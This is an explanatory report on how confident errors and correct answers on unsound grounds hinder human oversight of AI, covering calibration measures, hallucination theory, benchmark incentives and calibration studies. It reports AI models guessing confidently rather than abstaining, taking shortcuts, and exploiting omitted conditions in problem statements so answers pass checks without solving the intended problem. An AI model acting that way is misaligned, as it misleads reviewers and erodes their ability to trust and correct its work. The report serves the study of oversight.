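# Confident errors and right answers for wrong reasons: how they hinder organisations that oversee AI systems

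## What are the two failures, and why do they hinder oversight?

Organisations use AI systems, especially language models, to draft reports, answer questions, write code and recommend decisions about people. Someone in the organisation then has to decide which outputs to accept. Two failures make this hard. A confident error is a false output with no sign of doubt. An answer is right for the wrong reasons when it is correct but rests on grounds that do not establish it or that would fail in similar cases.

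Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information withdrew a paper shortly after publication, and that an AI system had invented eleven of its references. This is a case of confident error because an invented reference doesn't look tentative. It typically has an author, a title and a year, like the real ones around it.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reached a correct answer on doubtful grounds. The model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes together until one product matched. The six primes were correct, so a test that compares only final answers gives full marks, although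 the problem called for a derivation from number theory and the model had run a search.

Multiplying the six primes does prove that they are the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. But the case still meets the second half of the definition, because the search would fail in similar cases. It worked because consecutive primes of that size sit close together around the sixth root, which would be no guide to six primes of scattered sizes. This need not matter to a company that only wanted these six primes, but it should matter a good deal to one that plans to give the model harder factorisations next month.

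The model's search is a shortcut, meaning a cue or method that gives the right answer in the tested cases without the reasoning or evidence the task calls for. Ren and colleagues judge a method by its role in the solution. Trying candidate roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the trials cover every possibility. Recalling a likely answer and checking it against one condition, without ruling out the other possible answers, is a shortcut. A numerical computation is harmless if it checks a result the model has already derived, but not if it replaces the derivation.

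Answers and grounds can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound grounds | Unsound grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The reasoning or evidence establishes the answer and would do so in similar cases | Right for the wrong reasons: a lucky guess, a shortcut, a formula recalled where the task asked for its derivation |
| Wrong answer | A good method with bad material, such as correct arithmetic on an out-of-date price list | An invented reference, or a faulty derivation with a false result |

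A reviewer who sees only the answer, and has an independent way to check it, can tell whether it is right (the rows) but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound (the columns). Without an independent check, she cannot tell whether the answer is right either, and can judge it only by how sure it sounds. That is a poor guide, since an output from any of the four cells can sound fully confident.

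Many confident errors by language models are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that the model generates. However, a hallucination is not a confident error if it comes with a clear warning that it may be wrong. An image classifier that mislabels a scan with 99% certainty also makes a confident error, but without generating any statement, so the error is not a hallucination.

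A model's grounds for an answer are much harder to inspect than the answer itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that even the developers of general-purpose models often cannot meaningfully explain their models' behaviour. A reviewer may have the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Its usefulness depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a model's explanation describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether the answer is likely to be correct, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output).

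### What oversight requires

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In an organisation, that person needs the authority to reject an output and the information and time to judge it.

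EDPS gives examples of organisations that left out each of these. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, public employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. The advisers also had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Social media moderators often have seconds to judge an item.

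*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter list of four conditions. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Time is not a separate condition, but a lack of it can undermine the others. A reviewer with only a few seconds cannot learn enough, and in an extreme case cannot intervene before the output takes effect.

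The deployer has to arrange all this. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their work, usually without having built it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the EU's AI Act obliges deployers of high-risk systems, once those duties apply, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is missing from that list too, unless "support" includes it.

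Confident errors make it harder for reviewers to decide where to spend their time. A reviewer with two hundred outputs and one afternoon has to choose which to open, and visible doubt is the easiest cue to use. A model shows doubt most clearly when it abstains, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A system can also show a confidence score beside each output, and EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes such scores among the features of good oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could preselect the outputs that deserve a person's attention. But if the tool selects by confidence, it steers the reviewer away from confident errors. To catch them, she would have to check everything, which she does not have time to do. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading models still give confident but incorrect answers at significant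 rates, partly because of how developers train and test them.

Answers that are right for the wrong reasons do damage more slowly. An organisation that has seen a system get several hundred cases right will usually check the next hundred less closely, which is reasonable if whatever produced the successes will keep producing them. If a shortcut produced some of them, the record overstates what the system can do, and no single correct answer reveals this. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, makes the general point that some warning signals emerge only in the aggregate.

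A system's good record also makes reviewers less careful. Experiments in many settings have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work. If nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness".

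Both failures leave reviewers with the formal authority to reject an AI system's answer but make that authority harder to use. EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. When a system with a good record gives a confident answer with no visible flaw, a reviewer who rejects it has little to write when she has to explain why.

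### Measuring confidence on ten invented answers

Organisations can test whether a model's stated confidence is a useful guide for reviewers by measuring its calibration. Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a model gives, in words or numbers, when it answers. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

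In an invented example, a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 50%. Four of the answers given at 90% are right, and three of those given at 50% are right.

| Answers | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared gap for each answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.5 | right (1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
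| 9 and 10 | 0.5 | wrong (0) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the accuracy. The average confidence is (5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.70, and seven of the ten answers are right, so the gap is zero. The model looks perfectly calibrated by this measure, although answer 5 is a confident error.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by each band's share of the answers. In the upper band, the model's stated confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.8. In the lower band, its stated confidence is 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.6. Both gaps are 0.1 and each band holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The overall gap was zero only because overconfidence in the upper band cancelled underconfidence in the lower band.

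The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table adds up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.21. Squaring penalises confident errors heavily. Answer 5 alone contributes 0.81 of the 2.10, more than the three correct answers at 50% combined.

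AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 8 of them (four correct answers at 90% against two wrong ones at 50%). Another 10 pairs are tied, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in the remaining 3. The AUROC is therefore (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62.

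Suppose a second model answers the same ten questions, also gets seven right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its calibration gap is zero, and its ECE is also zero, which is better than the first model's. Its Brier score is the same as the first model's, at (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. A manager can rely on that confidence to estimate how many errors to expect, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which answer to check first. Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for that choice, so a deployer that plans to review by confidence should also ask for the AUROC.

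All these measures use only the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, so they count a correct answer reached through a shortcut as a full success.

### A thousand invented outputs

Consider a hypothetical example in which a system produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 850 are right on sound grounds, 70 are right on unsound grounds and 80 are wrong. The system gives 60 of the 80 wrong answers with high confidence. Two reviewers check whether answers are right, but not the grounds for them, and they never misjudge an answer they check. One checks only the low-confidence outputs, and the other checks all 1,000.

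| Kind of output | Number | Passed when the reviewer checks only low-confidence outputs | Passed when the reviewer checks every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound grounds | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Right, unsound grounds | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 920 |

Checking only low-confidence outputs catches 20 errors and misses 60, so about 6% of what the organisation accepts is false. Having found 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer may well report an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 8%.

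Checking every answer removes all 80 errors but requires 1,000 checks, and in many jobs an independent check takes about as much work as doing the task by hand. The 920 answers that pass are all correct, but 70 of them (7.6%) were reached in ways that give no reason to expect the next such answer to be right, and the reviewer cannot tell which ones they are.

Her clean result can then do harm. Suppose the organisation sees 92% accuracy, decides that checking every output is a waste, and has her review only low-confidence outputs from then on. The next 1,000 tasks look the same, but the shortcut behind the 70 lucky answers no longer works, so accuracy falls to 85% and errors rise from 80 to 150. If the model gives the 70 new errors with high confidence, her review still catches 20 errors and misses the other 130.

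## Why do language models state errors as confidently as truths?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers tune this base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They also compare versions by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Pretraining, benchmarks and tuning each contribute to confident errors, and the fluent wording of the answers hides these errors.

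*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of how pretraining and benchmarks contribute to confident errors. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how others score its models. Readers can check the mathematics themselves, but the claims about incentives need more care.

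### Pretraining on text without errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will generate errors even if its training text contains none, because generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that never generates a falsehood has, in effect, correctly classified every statement it might have produced as valid or invalid.

To make this exact, they use the model as a classifier. Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is higher than 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The share of the pile that it sorts wrongly sets a minimum for the model's own error rate:

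err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − V/E − δ

The right-hand column below shows this calculation for an invented case in which a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|
| err | The chance that a statement the model generates is an error | 364/365 |
| err_iiv | The share of the pile that the classifier sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") | 1/2 |
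| V | The number of valid statements | 1 |
| E | The number of plausible errors | 364 |
| δ | The gap between the model and the training text in how much probability each gives to statements above the threshold | 0 |

Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and misclassifies half the pile. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's real error rate.

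The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E, whereas the same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the classifier rejects valid statements, some of the training text's probability falls on statements below the threshold, and a model with a small δ must put about the same total probability on statements there. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that total, since each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest falls on errors.

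Kalai and colleagues use δ as a measure of miscalibration. It compares what the model generates with what the training text contains, and does not measure the confidence a model states in its answers. Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the outputs above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would not yet have reached its best point.

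The bound permits a low error rate when a model's δ is large. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, but its δ is large because that answer is far more common in its output than in its training text. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a database of questions and answers, connected to a calculator and programmed to abstain on everything else, would never hallucinate.

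### Facts that appear only once

A base model rarely makes spelling or grammar mistakes because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout its training text. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so the model can't infer the date if it never appeared in that text.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a small training set contains ten mentions of birthdays: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three local officials once each. The singleton rate is 3/10, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the data never mentioned, and a model that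 answers anyway has to guess.

On this reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/E, a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and δ. With E = 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the lower bound is about 19%. With only a million examples it falls below 8%, so the simple rule is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

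Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. A 50% hallucination rate fits the bound only if the models' miscalibration had also grown large, and they found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Hallucination also rose with the singleton rate in fine-tuned language models, but the size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they advise against using the formula to calculate a hallucination rate.

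Their paper later appeared in *PNAS*, which lists the paper's reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". Those initials and affiliations match two of the theory's authors. The experiments are still evidence, but a review by people with no stake in the theory would have been more convincing.

The singleton rate is a poor predictor of invented references, an important kind of error. Authors publicise their work, so a typical reference appears many times in the training data, on web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, but invented ones, like the eleven in the withdrawn Korean paper, are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that the rate sets only a minimum for errors, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database. This is plausible, but it explains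 the errors after the fact, and the theory cannot predict how many to expect.

A model poorly suited to the task may also explain errors in counting letters. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text in chunks that can span several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

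### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training removes some errors from pretraining, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess afterwards because most benchmarks reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. If a model guesses 365 birthdays that it doesn't know, it will on average gain one point and make 364 false statements.

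Deducting points for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants answers only when p exceeds a threshold t therefore sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain, and at exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

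Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Their review dates from mid-2025, and some developers have since begun to count errors. The *Nature* version of their paper cites Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

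Kalai and colleagues' test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring rule matters. The last column applies the 3-point penalty to the models' results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.46 |

A deployer that chose between the two models on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, which made more than three times as many errors as the other model, and its reviewers would have far more false answers to catch. Both scores in the last column are negative, so a model that refused every question would score higher than either.

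In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its average score, with one point deducted for each error, rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

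They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust its answers to the stakes. When the question stated a rule, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. However, stating the rule did not eliminate overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they were still answering many questions they should have left unanswered.

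These results establish that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it is less clear that the scores explain why models guess. Kalai and colleagues claim that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data and training methods, but they don't measure this. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it scores below o4-mini on accuracy, so developers can evidently resist the incentive these scores create.

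### Tuning on human preferences

Developers commonly tune a language model on human preferences. Raters compare answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers the raters prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores confident-sounding answers higher, the language model learns to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

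Evidence that tuning can damage calibration goes back to GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later models may not show the same pattern.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that overconfidence persists in six newer models. They chose models whose developers had released both base and tuned versions, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. They read confidence directly from the probabilities each model gave to the four options.

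| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, tuning alone added 0.13 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's, added another 0.03. Asking the models to state their confidence did not help. The tuned chat version had a higher ECE than the base version in all 18 comparisons, whether the models gave their confidence as a percentage, in words such as "high", or as the probability of the word "true".

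The most useful finding for deployers is that the tuned models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when it was in the assistant's part. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of what it just wrote therefore uses the format that inflates its confidence. Pasting the answer into a new message as the user's own text takes little effort and improved calibration on average with all three ways of asking.

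This is a little surprising because tuning on human feedback also makes models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists. A sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers than in its own. Both effects may occur in different situations, but the experiment suggests that sycophancy doesn't fully explain overconfidence.

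Comparing the base and finished versions of the six models cannot show how much of the damage comes from human preferences in particular, because the models went through several kinds of tuning. Studies of reward models offer more direct evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often favour highly confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the language model overconfident. Xiao and colleagues, also in 2025, blamed a narrowing effect in which a model tuned on preferences ignores alternative answers that may be right and puts too much probability on one. Reward models learn from raters, so raters probably prefer confident answers too. But a reward model can also learn a preference that its raters never had, and these findings don't rule that out.

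### Why the wording gives nothing away

A model can be uncertain without sounding uncertain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, but only if it knew the date. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The variation shows that the model had no settled answer, but a user who asks once sees only one date, which looks the same as a date that appeared many times in its training data.

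Language models state errors as confidently as truths because they produce both by the same process. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a language model predicts a plausible continuation instead of looking up a verified fact. Nothing in that process changes the style when the fact is missing, so the model writes an invented date, citation or legal clause in the form it has learned for real ones.

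The theory of pretraining also explains why language models get style right much more reliably than content. The form of a dissertation title recurs in thousands of documents, whereas the title of a particular dissertation may appear in only a few. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a plausible computer science title and a year, but none got either right. One named Harvard as the university and another named MIT, but the dissertation is from Carnegie Mellon.

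People who are making things up tend to stay vague, so specific detail is often a sign that a person knows the subject. A language model can produce specific detail as easily as vague text. Tuning may also add an assured opening, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that tuned models often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure". A reviewer learns more about whether an answer is right by asking the question several times than by judging the wording. The model's internal activations can also carry information about accuracy.

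### How well the explanation holds up

The account makes testable predictions, and several have held. Base models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear throughout the training data, but they often get obscure birthdays wrong. Models also respond to stated incentives. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty, its share of unanswered questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It had been leaving questions unanswered when it was able to guess. Nobody in this work has tested whether a developer that changed its benchmarks would train a model that guesses less.

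In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to an assumption in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, the source of the singleton rule. That paper treated every statement missing from the training data as equally likely to be true. Unseen statements actually differ in plausibility. Chemistry, for example, makes some claims about untested compounds much more likely to be true than others, and a model can learn those patterns. Under the 2024 paper's assumption, a model could almost never state a new truth, because true statements are so rare among all possible ones.

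Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half and all of a model's new statements come from the frontier, the model should produce about one discovery for every hallucination. A singleton rate of 20% would then mean roughly 10% false statements and 10% new truths. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more once-seen facts made more discoveries.

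The objection limits where the singleton rule applies but does not affect the more general bound, which does not rely on the rule's assumption about unseen statements. The rule still applies to birthdays, which are arbitrary, but many facts in office work are only partly arbitrary. A model that has never seen a particular contract may still guess its notice period correctly, because most contracts of that kind have the same one. It will make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, but some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, and so right for the wrong reasons.

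Abstention may also have theoretical limits. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or lose part of the range of valid ones. The database with a calculator avoids hallucination by giving up that range, and few organisations would pay for it. The disagreement in practice is over how many useful answers a deployer should give up to avoid one false one, which depends on the work. Kalai and colleagues admit that real users seldom state a confidence threshold for answering, so a model that abstains well when a test states the penalty for errors may not do so in an office.

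The account also explains little about errors in long chains of reasoning. It counts a faulty derivation as one more invalid output and does not estimate how often one will occur. But small error rates add up quickly. If each of ten steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, all ten are right only 82% of the time, and the steps sound equally confident whether or not one is wrong.

Misleading material in the prompt can also cause confident errors. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes hallucinations that come from the model itself from those that come from vague or misleading prompts. Giving a model documents or letting it search reduces hallucinations overall, but the model can then repeat false or outdated information from those sources. Suppose an employee asks about travel expenses and the system supplies last year's policy. The model may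 report the old limit accurately and have good reason to be confident in its reading, but the answer is still false. Rewarding abstention would not prevent this error, because the model had no reason to be uncertain.

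## How closely does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A deployer can ask a model to state the probability that each of its answers is correct. In recent tests, the best models' stated probabilities distinguished many of their right answers from their wrong ones, but were often far too high on hard problems. The probabilities also varied with the form of the question and with how researchers asked for them.

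### Fifteen models on 200 questions

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each model answered the whole set three times. With each answer, it gave the chance that it was right as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess.

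The set has four kinds of question, with fifty of each. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter. The remaining fifty ask for facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

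The table shows eight of the models and the one person who took the test. Its last column gives the Brier score each would have earned by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one flat figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
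| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a guesser who picks options at random and always states 25% confidence. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is harsh because the guesser is wrong three times out of four and gets its score by stating a confidence that matches its accuracy.

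The flat figure is a fairer standard. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1's stated confidence is still useful, although its Brier score is worse than the guesser's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures, taken as probabilities, do about as well as writing "69%" beside every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures, nearly all of which were either close to 25 or above 80, do much worse than a flat figure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated, though its Brier score differed from Claude Opus 4.6's by less than either model's score varied between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a clearer example of how models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Both were right about 69% of the time, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213 respectively (lower is better). A deployer who knew only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over the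 other.

The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It shows that a person can match the best models on this test, but it is very weak evidence about people in general.

The test is also narrow. All the questions are in English and multiple-choice, and few jobs require recalling details such as the fifth word of a chapter. On the unknowable questions, the models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, probably because some options were more plausible than others. A perfectly calibrated model would have stated higher confidence on these questions, although it would have had no better grounds for its answers.

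### One model on 87 open problems

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's confidence on much harder work. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes with differential equations. It was asked to choose open problems it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave each one a probability of success. Models from the same family then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using search tools, numerical computation and copies running in parallel. The model forecast its success before the work began, whereas stated confidence usually concerns an answer the model has already reached.

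The main analysis excludes thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three turned out to have no clear true-or-false form. The model answered the other two, but only by exploiting the omission of conditions from the problem statements.

One of those two concerned an equation with an adjustable number, a, and its statement did not exclude a = 0. The equation holds automatically at that value, so the model could refute the conjecture with a simple function that has no bearing on the intended problem. The other concerned varifolds, which are generalised surfaces that can have several layers. Its statement omitted the condition that each layer must count a whole number of times, and the model built a counterexample from layers with fractional weights.

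Both answers were correct for the questions as written, and both passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Khaitan and colleagues still counted them as failures, a judgement that required mathematicians who knew what the original authors had meant. An organisation that leaves a condition out of its instructions can miss this kind of failure, because the answer fits the wording.

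On the 87 remaining problems, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Successes expected | Problems solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.3 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.6 | 3 | 37.5% |
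| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 53.7 | 9 | 10.3% |

These figures are useless as probabilities. Anyone who planned around them would have expected about 54 solutions. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% would have scored 0.093.

But the model's figures, unlike a flat 10%, were useful for choosing which problems to try first. The share solved rose from about 5% in the two lowest confidence bands to 37.5% in the 80s, and the AUROC was 0.714. If a mathematician had time for only 17 problems, the 17 that the model rated at 75% or higher would include four of the nine it solved, while a random 17 would include fewer than two on average. However, the model's stated confidence for those 17 adds up to 13.5 expected successes, more than three times the actual number.

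One could try to correct the figures by reading "80-something" as "about 40%", but the corrected figure is very uncertain because only eight problems fall in that band. It would also apply only to this model on this kind of problem.

Even the ranking score of 0.714 is uncertain. Several of the nine solutions share a method, and a calculation that keeps related problems together gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. Khaitan and colleagues also do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it rated highly, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

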